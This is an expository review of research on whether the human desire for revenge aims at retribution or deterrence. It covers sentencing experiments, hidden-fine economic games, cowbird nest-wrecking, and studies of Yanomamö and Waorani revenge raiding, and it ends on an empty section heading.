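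Rehren and Zisman tested the popular explanation that people respond retributively by intuition and consider consequences only if they stop to reflect. They told some participants to think carefully before each request, and these participants made much the same choices as the others. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because the instruction slowed them by only about four seconds per request. Rehren and Zisman also suggest that deterrence may have scored so low because it takes several steps to see why the frequency of burglary should affect one burglar's sentence, whereas the relevance of the harm he did is obvious.

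### How well the pattern has held up

Osgood (2017), in *Is revenge about retributive justice, deterring harm, or both?*, reviewed research from social, consumer, evolutionary and organisational psychology and concluded that, overall, it favours retribution as the motive for revenge. People usually take revenge only for harms they consider unjust, avengers feel a moral duty to act, and facts about justice influence punishments most. As evidence for deterrence, Osgood cites economic games in which tit-for-tat retaliation prevents further harm. But those games measure what retaliation achieves, so they do not conflict with the findings about what motivates it.

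In 2022 a German psychology journal published nine preregistered studies that tested the earlier findings with new methods. The editorial, *What Drives Second- and Third-Party Punishment?*, pools the results of eight of them and finds a small to medium effect in favour of retribution. In one study, for example, Italians reacting to tax evasion gave more weight to the evader's intent than to how hard the evasion was to detect. The clearest exception was a study of German schoolchildren about nine years old, who rated retributive and preventive responses by teachers as equally appropriate. All the participants came from rich Western countries. The editors knew of no comparable tests elsewhere, although researchers have since run punishment experiments among the Mentawai of Indonesia.

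The study closest to the original supports it less than the editorial suggests. Molho, Twardawski and Fan (2022), in *What Motivates Direct and Indirect Punishment?*, replaced the crimes with everyday offences in a social setting. They asked 308 British adults how much the offender deserved punishment and whether they would confront him, gossip about him or exclude him. Seriousness again increased the desire to punish, but it accounted for 8% of the variation instead of 26%. Whether other guests would know about the punishment made no difference. However, participants who read that many guests would know did not think this more likely than participants who read that few would, so the result cannot show that people ignore publicity. When Molho and colleagues asked about motives directly, participants who endorsed deterrence wanted more punishment, while endorsing retribution made no difference.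 They interpret this as people again misunderstanding their own reasons, but that interpretation depends on the experiment, in which the information about publicity did not change what participants believed.

In another of the nine studies, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues told participants whether an offender had suffered from his punishment and whether he understood that he had done wrong. If he understood, they preferred a lighter sentence whether or not he had suffered. If he did not, they preferred a harsher one, especially when he had suffered little. The editors conclude that people mainly want the offender to understand that he did wrong and care less about his suffering. People can therefore base a sentence on desert without having a retributive motive in the strict sense of wanting the wrongdoer to suffer. Some of the students who gave the toxic dumper a year in jail may have wanted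 him to admit he was wrong more than they wanted him to suffer.

### Is seriousness a sign of retribution?

All these experiments assume that seriousness and blame matter to retribution but not to deterrence. Goodwin and Benforado dispute this in *Judging the Goring Ox* (2014). The Princeton students who sorted the facts had to put each one in a single category, so they could not say that a fact mattered for both purposes. Goodwin and Benforado instead asked 121 Americans to rate each fact's importance for each purpose on a scale from 1 to 5.

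| Fact about the crime | Importance for retribution | Importance for deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Harm done | 4.43 | 4.46 |
| Offender's motive | 3.81 | 3.67 |
| How often such crimes occur | 3.28 | 3.52 |
| Difficulty of detection | 2.85 | 3.27 |
| Publicity | 2.53 | 2.91 |

People considered the harm done the most important fact for both retribution and deterrence. A student who wanted only to deter might have given the toxic dumper a longer sentence than the embezzler, because toxic dumping is worse and more worth preventing.

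Carlsmith and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, and replied that in strict deterrence theory the seriousness of the crime does not count, so a rare murder might need less punishment than a common theft. This is hard to accept, since anyone who cares about consequences will go to more trouble to prevent a murder than a theft. Their better reply is that in some versions only the reason for the embezzlement changed, yet the sentences still differed. But Goodwin and Benforado's participants also rated motive as nearly as important for deterrence as for retribution. The criticism leaves intact the evidence that facts about deterrence have no effect, but it weakens the evidence that people are following desert instead.

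Goodwin and Benforado separated the motives for punishment by asking about animals that had attacked people. Such animals have been punished before. In 1386, after a sow bit a child, a court in Falaise, Normandy, had the sow injured in the same parts of the body and then hanged. The 204 people the researchers asked mostly doubted that killing one shark would teach other sharks a lesson, giving an average answer of 1.46 on a scale from 1 to 9. Killing the shark cannot teach that shark anything either, so the only motives left are retribution and the wish to remove a dangerous animal.

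Participants were more inclined to think that an animal that had killed deserved to die when they saw its victim as a greater loss. The victims ranged from a German shepherd to a homeless man to a ten-year-old girl. Participants also thought that the guilty animal deserved to be killed more than an almost identical innocent one of the same species did. In later studies, the same differences affected how far participants accepted making the animal suffer as it died. Retributive feelings explained the differences, but concern for consequences did not. These studies are better evidence for a retributive motive than the sentencing experiments, because their design removes deterrence instead of relying on people to ignore it.

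### From strangers' verdicts to personal revenge

The volunteers in most of these studies were strangers to both the offender and the victim, and had nothing to lose by setting a sentence on paper. A victim who wants revenge may still respond to the same facts. *The Importance of Unfair Intentions and Outcome Inequality for Punishment* (Hechler and Kessler, 2022) compared victims with third parties in an economic game. The victims punished more harshly, but both groups responded to malicious intentions and to unequal outcomes. This gives some reason to think that findings about strangers' motives apply to avengers too, at least when the offence is about money in a laboratory.

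The inference from motive to function is much weaker. Detection rates are police statistics, and publicity in these stories meant press coverage. Both help a government decide how severe its penalties should be. If the desire for revenge evolved to deter people from harming the avenger, it should respond to cues that an individual could notice for himself, such as whether there were witnesses and whether he would meet the offender again. Carlsmith and colleagues varied none of these cues. If a student ignores how often embezzlers escape, that is not evidence against the deterrent function, because his ancestors never needed to know such rates.

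This objection explains why people might ignore percentages better than it explains why they might ignore secrecy or an audience. Herders did not have detection rates, but they could tell a theft by night from a theft in daylight, and a thief who steals in secret might well need a heavier punishment when caught, because he will usually get away with it. Herders had no newspapers, but their neighbours gossiped. Molho and colleagues might have tested the effect of an audience if their participants had noticed it. They cite earlier experiments in which people punished more when others were watching and preferred to punish those they expected to deal with again. A desire that evolved to deter would lead people to do both, though concern for their reputation could also explain the effect of being watched.

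The students who ignored the likelihood of another offence are harder to explain, because victims most need to discourage an offender who will probably do it again. But the students were not going to be his next victims. Punishment may also fail to deter a man who has offended repeatedly, so the likelihood of another offence could be a reason to punish him more or to punish him less.

The facts that did affect sentences, seriousness and intent, cannot settle the question of function either. If the desire to punish evolved to deter, it should be stronger after a great harm, which is more worth preventing, and after a deliberate one. We would expect the same if it evolved to protect the group. The experiments would have counted against the deterrent hypothesis if people had ignored seriousness and intent, but people took both into account.

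Goodwin and Benforado's shark study bears on whether the retributive motive is a commitment device or a shortcut for calculation. As the commitment argument predicts, participants still believed that the guilty shark deserved to die even though executing it would teach sharks nothing. But they only had to tick a box, and they might have let the shark go if they had had to pay for the boat.

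## Costly experiments: paying for punishment the offender never discovers

To measure how much people will give up to punish a wrongdoer, economists use games in which players can spend real money to fine one another. Volunteers often pay to fine a stranger they will never meet again. *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas* notes that researchers have traditionally read such fines as retribution, because a one-round game gives the offender no chance to behave better later.

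A player who is fined for keeping too much in a laboratory game may treat the next stranger he meets outside it better, and the person who paid for the fine may have hoped for that. Brain scans do not show whether people punish for revenge or deterrence, because the reward regions active during punishment also respond to the prospect of distant rewards, which could include a reformed offender. Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, therefore let people pay for hidden punishment. This takes money from the offender but cannot teach him anything, because he never learns that he was punished.

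### A fine that leaves no trace

Each game had three players who never met: a punisher, a bystander and a trustee. The punisher and the bystander each began with 5 Swiss francs, which they could entrust to the trustee. The researchers multiplied any entrusted money by a whole number between 2 and 6. The trustee then returned none, a quarter or half of one player's multiplied money, and a computer chose how much the other player got back. Finally, the punisher received another 5 francs and could spend any amount of it to cut the trustee's earnings. Every 0.10 francs he spent removed 0.20.

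People who play such games expect others to repay trust, so a trustee who chose to send back nothing broke a rule that everyone understood. In some games his choice affected the punisher, who was then the victim. In others it affected the bystander, and the punisher was a third party who had lost nothing. Every game had three players, whereas earlier comparisons of victims and third parties had put two players in one game and three in the other. The difference matters because people punish differently in front of an audience.

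In the open games, the trustee received a letter saying whether the punisher had fined him and by how much. In the hidden games he received only his money, and he could not tell from the amount whether he had been fined. He had chosen a share to send back rather than a sum, and the researchers did not tell him how much he had received in total or how much the computer had returned. If he ended with 20 francs, the multiplier might have been 2, with nothing returned to either player and no fine. Or it might have been 4, so that he received 40 francs, returned nothing to the punisher, lost 10 when the computer repaid the bystander, and lost another 10 because the punisher spent all 5 of his francs on a fine. The punishers had to pass a quiz on the difference between open and hidden games before playing.

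People might impose a hidden fine for reasons other than retribution. Someone who hates earning less than others, or who enjoys other people's losses, might fine a rich trustee whatever he had done. In a further set of games, the computer therefore chose what both players got back. The sums matched those in the other games, but the trustee was not responsible for them.

Each motive predicts a different pattern. A man who wanted only to deter would fine unfair trustees more than fair ones in the open games, and would treat them alike when the fine was hidden or the computer had made the choice. A man who wanted retribution would also fine unfair trustees in the hidden games, but would not blame them for the computer's choices. Someone who cared only about payoffs would punish low returns in all three situations.

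The punishers were 111 men with an average age of 23, and each played 54 games against different people. The researchers had collected the decisions of real bystanders and trustees beforehand, so they could give every punisher the same games without deceiving him. They paid him for one game, drawn at random at the end, so any fine might cost him money.

### What the men paid for

Many men paid for fines that the trustee would never discover, and they paid more when he had sent back nothing. Crockett and colleagues report the size of each effect as Cohen's *d*, which by convention is medium at 0.5 and large at 0.8.

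| Effect on punishment | Victims: whether they punished | Victims: how much they spent | Third parties: whether they punished | Third parties: how much they spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the trustee's return, open games | 1.08 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Size of the trustee's return, hidden games | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Extra effect of a low return in hidden games when the trustee, not the computer, had chosen it | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

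One can reproduce these figures from the test statistics and the number of men, so they measure how consistently the men distinguished between the games, not the size of the difference in francs. The weakest result, the amount third parties spent in hidden games, just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.052).

Open punishment was more frequent and heavier than hidden punishment, although each franc spent removed the same amount of money in both cases. Among victims, the gap was widest when the trustee had returned nothing (*d* = 0.71 for whether they punished and 0.68 for how much they spent). Third parties also spent more when the trustee would know (*d* = 0.66). So the men valued both the fine and the trustee's knowing about it.

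Victims punished more often than third parties (*d* = 0.81) and spent more (*d* = 0.65). Crockett and colleagues traced much of this gap to retribution. In hidden games, victims imposed heavier fines than third parties did on trustees who had chosen to return nothing (*d* = 0.52), but the two groups did not differ reliably when the computer had made the choice. Victims also did not care reliably more than third parties about whether the trustee would find out. This last result fits a little poorly with the theory that the desire evolved to protect the avenger, since a victim has more reason than an onlooker to want the offender to learn his lesson. But failing to find a difference among 111 men is not strong evidence that there is none.

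A few men even fined trustees who had returned half the money, and they spent as much on these fines when the trustee would never find out as when he would. Crockett and colleagues interpret this as a wish to harm fair players, without any intent to send a message.

After the games, the men rated on a five-point scale how far various motives had influenced them. Retribution averaged 1.75 and deterrence 3.06. Men who rated deterrence higher tended to spend more on open than on hidden fines for the worst trustees (*r* = 0.42, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The retribution ratings had no connection with hidden punishment (*r* = 0.02) or with anything else the men did. Judging from the published statistics, these correlations come from only about 45 of the 111 men, perhaps those who had punished at all, so a modest relation could have been missed. The questionnaire was therefore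 no better a guide to retribution than the opinion surveys on the death penalty, perhaps because some men preferred not to admit to that motive.

The punishers were all young men at one Swiss laboratory, and none could spend more than 5 francs on a fine. Each man played both open and hidden games in the same session, so he might have guessed that the researchers expected him to treat them differently. The researchers also recorded every choice, so they knew about even the hidden fines.

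The pattern extends to young children. Marshall, Yudkin and Crockett (2021), in *Children punish third parties to satisfy both consequentialist and retributive motives*, gave 251 children aged about five to seven the chance to punish a wrongdoer at some loss to themselves. The children did so even when the punishment could only harm him, and considerably more often when it would also teach him a lesson.

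### What the offender is supposed to learn

A punisher may want the offender to know about the punishment because he hopes it will improve the offender's behaviour. Crockett and colleagues point out that he may also want the offender to feel bad, and a fine that arrives with a letter hurts in a way that an unnoticed loss does not. In that case, some of what they counted as deterrence was retribution. Or the punisher may want the offender to understand that he did wrong, as the people in Eyal Aharoni's study apparently did.

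Molnar, Chaudhry and Loewenstein (2020), in *It's Not about the Money. It's about Sending a Message!*, tried to separate these wishes by making people choose between a heavy fine and an explanation. They paired strangers online and had one of each pair divide 50 tedious tasks, moving sliders on a screen, between the two of them for equal pay. The only divisions on offer were grossly unfair, though the other person did not know this. As a result, 805 people learned that a partner had left them 40 or 45 of the 50 tasks. The researchers then announced a surprise $1 bonus for the partner. The person with most of the work could leave the bonus alone or, without paying anything, cut it by $0.50 or $0.90. The partner did not know that the bonus could have been larger.

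The $0.90 cut always arrived without a word. The researchers varied the message that accompanied the $0.50 cut, and different people saw different versions.

| Message with the $0.50 cut | Share who chose this cut |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| The bonus is smaller by $0.50 | 26% |
| It is smaller because the recipient was unfair to his partner | 41% |
| It is smaller because the partner decided to reduce it for that unfairness | 34% |

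With no message available, 43% chose the larger cut, $0.90, and in all nearly two-thirds of people punished a partner who would never find out. When they could explain themselves, many chose the $0.50 cut instead, so that the offender would learn why. The share who punished nobody barely changed.

Merely telling the partner about the loss raised the share from 20% to 26%, which could easily be due to chance. People also expected the partner to feel equally bad whichever message he received, so they did not choose the explanation because they thought it would hurt more. Some did hope to improve him, and those who believed that the smaller cut would make him treat others better were likelier to choose it. But allowing for this belief reduced the effect of the explanation only from 15 percentage points to about 12. That calculation relies on people's reports of what they expected, collected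 after they chose, and Crockett and colleagues found reasons to distrust such reports.

Molnar and colleagues report very little evidence for pure retribution, which seems to contradict the Zurich experiment. Much of the disagreement is about the word "retributive". Molnar and colleagues use it for a wish that the offender feel bad, and class a wish to reduce his money as fairness. Crockett and colleagues count it as retribution when someone pays to make a wrongdoer poorer because of what he did, even if he never notices. In the online study, people who could send no message most often chose to leave their partner with $0.10, though on average they thought this would make the partner feel neither good nor bad. If suffering means feeling pain, hidden punishment is a poor measure of the wish to make someone suffer, but a better measure of the wish to leave him worse off than he would have been.

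Molnar and colleagues also had no condition in which a computer made the choices, so they cannot tell people who punished unfairness from people who wanted to even things out after doing most of the work. Punishing was free, so their figures don't show how much anyone would pay to do it. But half their volunteers were women, who were about 11 percentage points less likely than men to choose the $0.90 cut. An all-male sample, like the one in Zurich, may therefore overstate how much people in general punish.

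### Fines announced before and after the offence

Another way to separate the motives is to change when people learn about a punishment. Tan and Xiao (2018), in *Third-Party Punishment*, used a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators earned 30 tokens each, two cheats earned 20 each, and a cheat who met a cooperator earned 40 and left the other 15. Either player could then pay 5 tokens to propose a fine for the other. A third party decided whether to approve the fine and how large it should be. The third party paid nothing, and a lottery set his earnings, so neither thrift nor envy should have affected his decision.

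Some third parties knew that the players would see their decisions about fines before choosing whether to cooperate, so a fine could discourage cheating. Others knew that the players would see the decisions only after the game, too late to prevent any cheating. Someone who cared only about deterrence would approve fines in the first case but not in the second.

People deciding alone approved 59% of the fines for cheats when the players would know about them in advance and 57% when they would not. Groups of three, who discussed each case by electronic chat until they agreed, approved 43% when the players would know and 24% when they would not. When the player who proposed the fine had cooperated, groups approved 57% and 34%, respectively. Tan and Xiao conclude that individuals give little weight to the deterrent effect of a fine and that groups give it more.

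The evidence for the contrast between individuals and groups is weaker than the percentages make it appear. Only about thirty individuals or groups faced each version, the difference between the groups' reaction and the individuals' was not significant by the usual standard, and a real difference of ten points among individuals could have gone undetected. The finding is also weaker evidence of hidden motives than the Zurich result. The cheat eventually learned of his fine, so a third party who approved it after the game might still have hoped to influence his behaviour in later life. But the groups' lower approval rate needs some explanation, since they had nothing to lose by approving. Perhaps people who have to justify a fine to their companions look for a reason that refers to the future, as the men in Zurich did when they filled in a questionnaire.

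### Refutation or misfire

Hidden punishment refutes the claim that people punish only to deter, but punishment may still have a deterrent function. The economist Herbert Gintis used earlier experiments to argue against such a function in a commentary on the theory of McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak. He thought their theory "implausible", partly because people in the laboratory pay to punish those who have been mean to strangers, although they can gain neither money nor reputation from it.

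In reply, McCullough and colleagues pointed to the yellow-bellied marmots of Colorado, large ground squirrels that have not met a wolf since farmers and ranchers exterminated the local packs in the 1930s. When researchers show them a life-sized flat picture of a wolf, the marmots stop feeding, run and hide. They do not react this way to similar pictures of harmless animals or of the predators that still hunt them. Running from a picture wastes feeding time and does not protect the marmots, but nobody concludes that the response evolved for some purpose other than avoiding wolves. The deterrent hypothesis explains the driver's anger on the motorway as the same kind of misfire.

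McCullough and colleagues argue that human minds may likewise assume by default that any encounter is likely to lead to others, whatever a person knows about the current one. This would also explain why passing a quiz makes no difference. Similarly, a person standing behind glass at the top of a tower can know that he cannot fall and still feel afraid.

McCullough and colleagues were responding to experiments in which the punisher and the offender would never meet again. Punishment that the offender never discovers is harder to explain. Strangers may have been rare in the Pleistocene, but people could still act in secret, and a herder in any age could have poisoned a thief's goat by night. Selection therefore had the chance to produce a desire for revenge that lost its force when the offender would never know. The commitment argument does not explain why the desire should persist in such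 cases, since it already has difficulty explaining why people would not calculate and retaliate only in front of witnesses.

However, the fines in Zurich were unusually secret, because the trustee did not even know that he had lost anything. A thief who finds his goat poisoned doesn't know who did it, but he knows that he has lost a goat, and he may well suspect someone. Outside a laboratory, it is hard to do serious harm to people without their noticing, so our ancestors may have had little need for a desire to punish that depended on whether the offender would notice the harm. The men punished less when the trustee would not know, but they still punished, which fits a desire that responds only partly to secrecy.

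Crockett and colleagues point out another possibility. In most evolutionary models, punishment works by leaving uncooperative individuals with fewer descendants rather than by reforming them, so it makes no difference whether they know they were punished. If the desire to punish evolved in that way, hidden punishment still serves the function for which the desire evolved.

The marmot example is persuasive because there is independent evidence that wolves once hunted marmots, and because other pictures do not have the same effect. The case for revenge relies on what we know about ancestral life, which is much less certain, but an experiment could provide something like the comparison between pictures. In Zurich, the punishers learned from written instructions that a fine was secret. If the desire for revenge responds to what our ancestors could see and hear, it should weaken further when the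 punisher can watch the offender collect his money, smiling and unaware. If men who watched him paid as much to punish him as those who only read about him, it would be harder to blame the hidden fines on an artificial setting.

Third-party punishment allows another test. *Looking Under the Hood of Third-Party Punishment Reveals Design for Personal Benefit* argues that people who anonymously punish the mistreatment of others are using a psychology that evolved to defend their own interests in small, face-to-face communities. If they punish because they fear that the offender would treat them the same way, they should lose interest in punishing him when they have good evidence that he would treat them well. That evidence should make little difference if they punish because he broke a rule.

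The most direct test is whether avengers want offenders to know who punished them. A thief who knows who beat him learns to leave that person alone, whereas one who knows only that somebody beat him for stealing learns to be careful about stealing. A desire that evolved to protect the avenger himself should therefore make him want to be identified. Molnar and colleagues came close to testing this, and their volunteers showed no such wish. When the message explained the reason for the $0.50 cut, 41% chose it, compared with 34% when the message added that the partner had made the decision. The difference could be due to chance, and "your partner" barely identifies anyone when two strangers meet once online. The test would be fairer among people who know one another and expect to meet again.

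## Whether retaliation deters and whether avengers gain

People may want an offender to know why he was punished, but that does not show whether he will behave better. If the desire for revenge has a deterrent function, retaliation must have changed how others treated the avenger in ways that benefited him more than retaliating harmed him. Nobody can check this for the Pleistocene, so researchers have studied laboratory games, other animals and a few societies whose men avenged deaths within living memory.

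### Threats and retaliation in the laboratory

McCullough and colleagues describe a 1977 experiment in which Diamond had male undergraduates write an essay, which an accomplice then harshly criticised. The men came back 24 hours later and could give the critic ten electric shocks, choosing the strength of each. The shocks were fake, but the men did not know that. Half of them believed that they would then swap places with the critic and receive shocks themselves. The men who did not expect to be shocked gave stronger shocks.

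The fear of retaliation restrained these men, but they were avengers themselves. The critic had insulted them, and they held back from punishing him because he could hurt them in return. The result therefore explains why a herder might leave a vengeful thief alone as well as why a thief might leave a vengeful herder alone. The theory also needs a thief to infer from one beating that another would follow, which the experiment didn't test because the experimenter had told the men to expect shocks.

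Molm (1997) analysed five experiments in which pairs dealt with each other for 250 consecutive rounds. In each round, a person could reward his partner, punish him or do neither. The more often people punished in reply to a punishment or a withheld reward, the more often the pair rewarded each other. The partner who retaliated more often against punishment also benefited more. Pairs whose members punished regardless of what the other had just done rewarded each other less.

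These are associations, because the players chose how often to retaliate, and pairs who were getting on well may have had the patience to punish selectively. But if harshness alone had brought good treatment, punishing at random should have worked too. Partners seem to have responded to the connection between what they did and what happened to them next.

A threat can also work without anyone carrying it out. The dictator game is an ultimatum game in which the second player cannot refuse the offer. McCullough and colleagues put the typical offer at about 28% of the money in the dictator game and about 40% in the ultimatum game. On a stake of $10, the power to refuse is worth about $1.20 to the second player.

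However, the proposer does not know whether the responder would refuse a mean offer, so he offers the same amount either way. Both kinds of responder collect $4 from a generous proposer, but when a mean one offers $1, the meek responder takes it and the vengeful responder refuses it and gets nothing. This is Friedman and Singh's viability problem again, since only the vengeful give up money to sustain offers that benefit everyone. The comparison is good evidence that the possibility of retaliation deters, but no evidence that an individual gains by being vengeful.

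McCullough and colleagues interpret games in which players contribute to a common pool as showing that punishment raises cooperation most when the punisher loses little compared with the punished, the same people deal with each other repeatedly, and they can announce their intentions. The herder's nine-day chase after a thief he never expected to see again met none of these conditions.

### Cowbirds and warblers

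The zoologists Clutton-Brock and Parker argued in 1995 that retaliation is common among animals and benefits the retaliator because the offender becomes less likely to repeat the injury. They defined punishment as harm that an animal inflicts at some loss to its own fitness but that benefits it later. Because the definition includes this later benefit, researchers need an experiment to tell whether a particular animal is punishing or merely attacking.

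McCullough and colleagues' examples of animal retaliation include Hoover and Robinson's (2007) experiment on the brown-headed cowbird. Cowbirds lay their eggs in other species' nests and leave the hosts to raise the chicks. Hoover and Robinson studied warblers nesting in boxes that kept out other predators. They removed the cowbird egg from some nests, as a host that rejected it would, and left it in others. Where cowbirds could still get in, 56% of the nests without the egg were wrecked, against 6% of those that kept it. Where the researchers shut the cowbirds out, no nests were wrecked. Warblers whose nests had lost the cowbird egg raised about 60% fewer young than those that kept it, so a host does better to accept the egg.

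This looks like deterrence, and over many generations it could favour warblers that tolerate strange eggs. It also gives cowbirds a benefit that doesn't depend on any warbler changing its behaviour. A warbler that loses its nest usually builds another, and the cowbirds laid in 85% of the new ones, so a cowbird that destroys a nest gets a second chance to breed within weeks. Cowbirds also wrecked 20% of the nests in which they had never laid, where there was no rejection to punish. People who retaliate may likewise benefit whether or not the victim learns anything.

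### Yanomamö men who had killed

The best-known evidence that human avengers gain comes from the Yanomamö of southern Venezuela and northern Brazil. The anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's *Life Histories, Blood Revenge, and Warfare in a Tribal Population* (1988) covers 12 villages with 1,394 inhabitants, where violence caused about 30% of deaths among adult men. Most raids were meant to avenge an earlier killing. The raiders had a particular man they most wanted to kill, but after walking for up to five days they usually shot the first man they came across and ran. Everyone whose arrow had hit him went through a purification ritual back home and was then known as an *unokai*.

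Of the men aged 25 or over, 44% were *unokai*. On average, *unokai* had 4.91 children and 1.63 wives, while other men had 1.59 children and 0.63 wives. Chagnon also gave the figures by age.

| Estimated age | *Unokai* (number of men) | Other men (number) | Children per *unokai* | Children per other man | Wives per *unokai* | Wives per other man |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–24 | 5 | 78 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
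| 25–30 | 14 | 58 | 1.57 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| 31–40 | 43 | 61 | 2.83 | 2.02 | 1.14 | 0.97 |
| Over 41 | 75 | 46 | 6.99 | 4.19 | 2.09 | 1.17 |

Much of the threefold difference in children is due to age. More than half of the *unokai* were in the oldest group, compared with about a fifth of the other men. If the other men had been as old as the *unokai*, they would have averaged about 3.0 children and 1.0 wives, so the advantage after adjusting for age was about 60% in both. Chagnon did separate men by age, although Singing to the Plants (2009), a blog that collects objections to the study, says he did not. But his oldest group runs from men in their early forties to the very old, and he had to estimate every age, so the *unokai* in it may have been older than the other men in it.

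The blog's other objections are stronger. One is that a man might be labeled *unokai* because he went through the ritual after shooting an arrow into someone already dead, or after claiming to have killed by sorcery. Chagnon left deaths by sorcery out of his count of violent deaths, but he also records one victim whom 15 men had shot, and 60% of the *unokai* had taken part in only one killing. The label identifies the men who joined in, who may not have been the most vengeful.

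The table also leaves out the dead. If many men are killed while trying to avenge their kin, the survivors may have large families even though the average avenger does badly. Chagnon recognized this problem and responded with data on 15 recent killings. Four of the victims were female and nine were males under 30, few of whom were likely to have been *unokai*. This doesn't answer the problem, because a man who dies on his first raid never becomes an *unokai*. Chagnon would have needed to know how many of the nine were raiding when they died or had provoked the attack, and he did not have their histories.

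The anthropologist Brian Ferguson objected that many killers were headmen, who have more wives and children than other men anyway. *Yanomami Warfare* (Traditions of Conflict) replies that leaving headmen out would also bias the results. If killing helps a man become headman, and headmen marry more, leaving them out hides this benefit of killing. Chagnon says that every headman in his study was an *unokai*, so it is impossible to tell from the figures whether a man became headman because he had killed, or became headman because he had many relatives and then had to lead the raids. However, Chagnon found that *unokai* were no more likely than others to come from the largest descent groups. He also thought that becoming one was part of a wider pattern of ambition, hard work and willingness to take risks.

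### Were killers safer?

Even if killers had more children, deterrence may not be the reason. Chagnon thought they had more children mainly because they had more wives, either by abducting women or because women's families preferred them as husbands. A man could gain a wife in either way without making anyone afraid to rob him.

Chagnon looked for a deterrent effect. He reasoned that if killing made a man's enemies wary, *unokai* should lose fewer close relatives to violence than other men, but they lost about as many. He offered two explanations. First, villages split and relatives scatter, so a man cannot protect a brother who lives several days away. Second, a killer who frightens off raiders protects everyone around him, including the men who stayed at home. The second explanation may well be right, but it leaves the viability problem unsolved, because those men got the protection without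 the danger.

One story in the article is better evidence that restraint invites attack. In January 1965, raiders killed the headman of a village of about 75 people. His death so demoralised the others that for about a year they refused to retaliate. They took refuge with neighbouring groups, whose men decided they were cowards, openly seduced their women and took some by force, correctly expecting that nobody would fight back. The group recovered its independence only after a series of revenge raids. Ten years later it was still raiding the headman's killers, who by then lived nearly four days' walk away.

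The neighbours in this story drew the inference that general deterrence needs. But this is one case, and the reputation belonged to the village, as in Friedman and Singh's model. A man who kept finding excuses to drop out of raids was also ridiculed at home, and others pursued his wife. The Yanomamö may not represent ancestral conditions either. *History, Explanation, and War among the Yanomami* (2015) disputes Chagnon's picture of a people living as they had for countless generations, untouched by the outside world, and critics have blamed some of the fighting on the machetes and metal pans he brought.

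### Waorani raiders and Nyangatom cattle thieves

The Waorani of Ecuador may have had the highest homicide rate of any society known to anthropologists. *Life histories, blood revenge, and reproductive success among the Waorani of Ecuador* (Stephen Beckerman and colleagues, 2009) draws on interviews with 121 elders of both sexes and complete raiding histories for 95 warriors. It avoids the main weaknesses of Chagnon's comparison by including dead men as well as living ones, counting raids instead of relying on a title, and allowing for age. According to Penn State's summary of the study, *Warriors do not always get the girl*, the more aggressive men had no more wives or children than the milder ones, and fewer of their children lived to reproductive age.

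Beckerman and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference. Yanomamö wars had quiet periods in which a successful raider could marry and raise children. The Waorani had no such periods, and would start killing again over something that had happened in their grandparents' time. They wanted to eliminate the other side, so they did not stop when the deaths were even.

That aim may also explain why their violence would have been such a poor deterrent. A threat deters an enemy only if he expects to be safe when he holds back. Someone who expects the Waorani to attack him whatever he does has no reason to leave them alone, and some reason to strike first. Molm's players were in the same position when their partners punished them at random.

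The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Chagnon compared killers with men who had never killed, whereas Beckerman and colleagues compared more and less zealous warriors. A man who joined one raid to avenge his brother would count as fierce in the first study and mild in the second. A moderate readiness to retaliate may bring an advantage that an excessive one does not. Chagnon's killers might also have lost their advantage if he had included men who had died. The Waorani figures do not show whether zealous raiding led to fewer children or the reverse, since a man with few children to feed may be freer to go raiding.

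Glowacki and Wrangham, in *Warfare and reproductive success in a tribal population*, studied the Nyangatom, herders on the border of Ethiopia and South Sudan who raid their neighbours for cattle. Among 91 younger men, who averaged almost three small raids each during the study, those who raided more had no more wives or children. Among 29 elders, the 11 remembered as great raiders in their youth had more wives and children than the others. Marriage there requires a payment of more than 30 cattle. A young man gives his captured animals to older relatives and can claim a return years later, which would explain why the benefit came late. People may also be more likely to remember a man with many wives as a great raider. The Nyangatom profited from the cattle, so the study provides little evidence about revenge.

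### Counter-revenge and excess

If the target of revenge also wants revenge, each blow can provoke another. *Rage, Revenge, and Religion*, by Boster, Yost and Peeke, describes such a cycle among the Waorani, whose men answered the death of relatives by attacking their enemies, although their language has no term for revenge killing. The University of Utah's *War and marriage* describes research that used 550 reports to reconstruct 49 separate raids between 1917 and 1970, about one a year among a people who numbered only some 500 at peaceful contact in 1958. According to *When cooperation begets cooperation*, two men took part in or provoked the great majority of Waorani raids, but their reputations did not protect them from being killed in revenge. Beckerman thought that by 1958 the Waorani were "well along in the process of killing themselves off".

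Some of the people in these cycles wanted to end them. In 1987, a young Yanomamö man who had trained as a nurse in the territorial capital excitedly told Chagnon that he had discovered police and laws there. He had asked the governor for both, so that his people would no longer have to fight wars of revenge and live in constant fear. Other small-scale societies ended such cycles by letting a killer's family pay compensation.

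McCullough and colleagues cite a 1982 study by Felson, who found that the presence of a third person doubled the likelihood that an argument between two men in the street would turn violent. They count this in favour of their theory, since a man whose reputation is at stake should retaliate more when someone is watching. But an audience puts both men's reputations at stake and gives each a reason not to back down. Retaliating in front of others is therefore more valuable as a warning, but also more likely to start a fight that neither man wanted.

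Avengers also do more harm than deterrence seems to require. In a 2019 review, Jackson, Choi and Gelfand gathered evidence that people do not consciously consider deterrence when they decide how to take revenge, and sometimes take it in ways that make no sense as deterrence. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* that the desire for revenge either evolved to deter and now operates in circumstances where it does so badly, or evolved partly for other reasons.

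Some revenge that looks excessive may not be, because it has to be compared with what deterrence would need, not with the original offence. A beating that costs a thief three times what he stole is too mild to deter if the herder catches only one thief in four. The Yanomamö practice of killing almost anyone from the offender's village is harder to defend as deterrence. It could push a killer's relatives to restrain him, but Yanomamö villages had no judges or chiefs with the power to do so, and each revenge killing gave the victim's family a new death to avenge.

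### What a present benefit can prove

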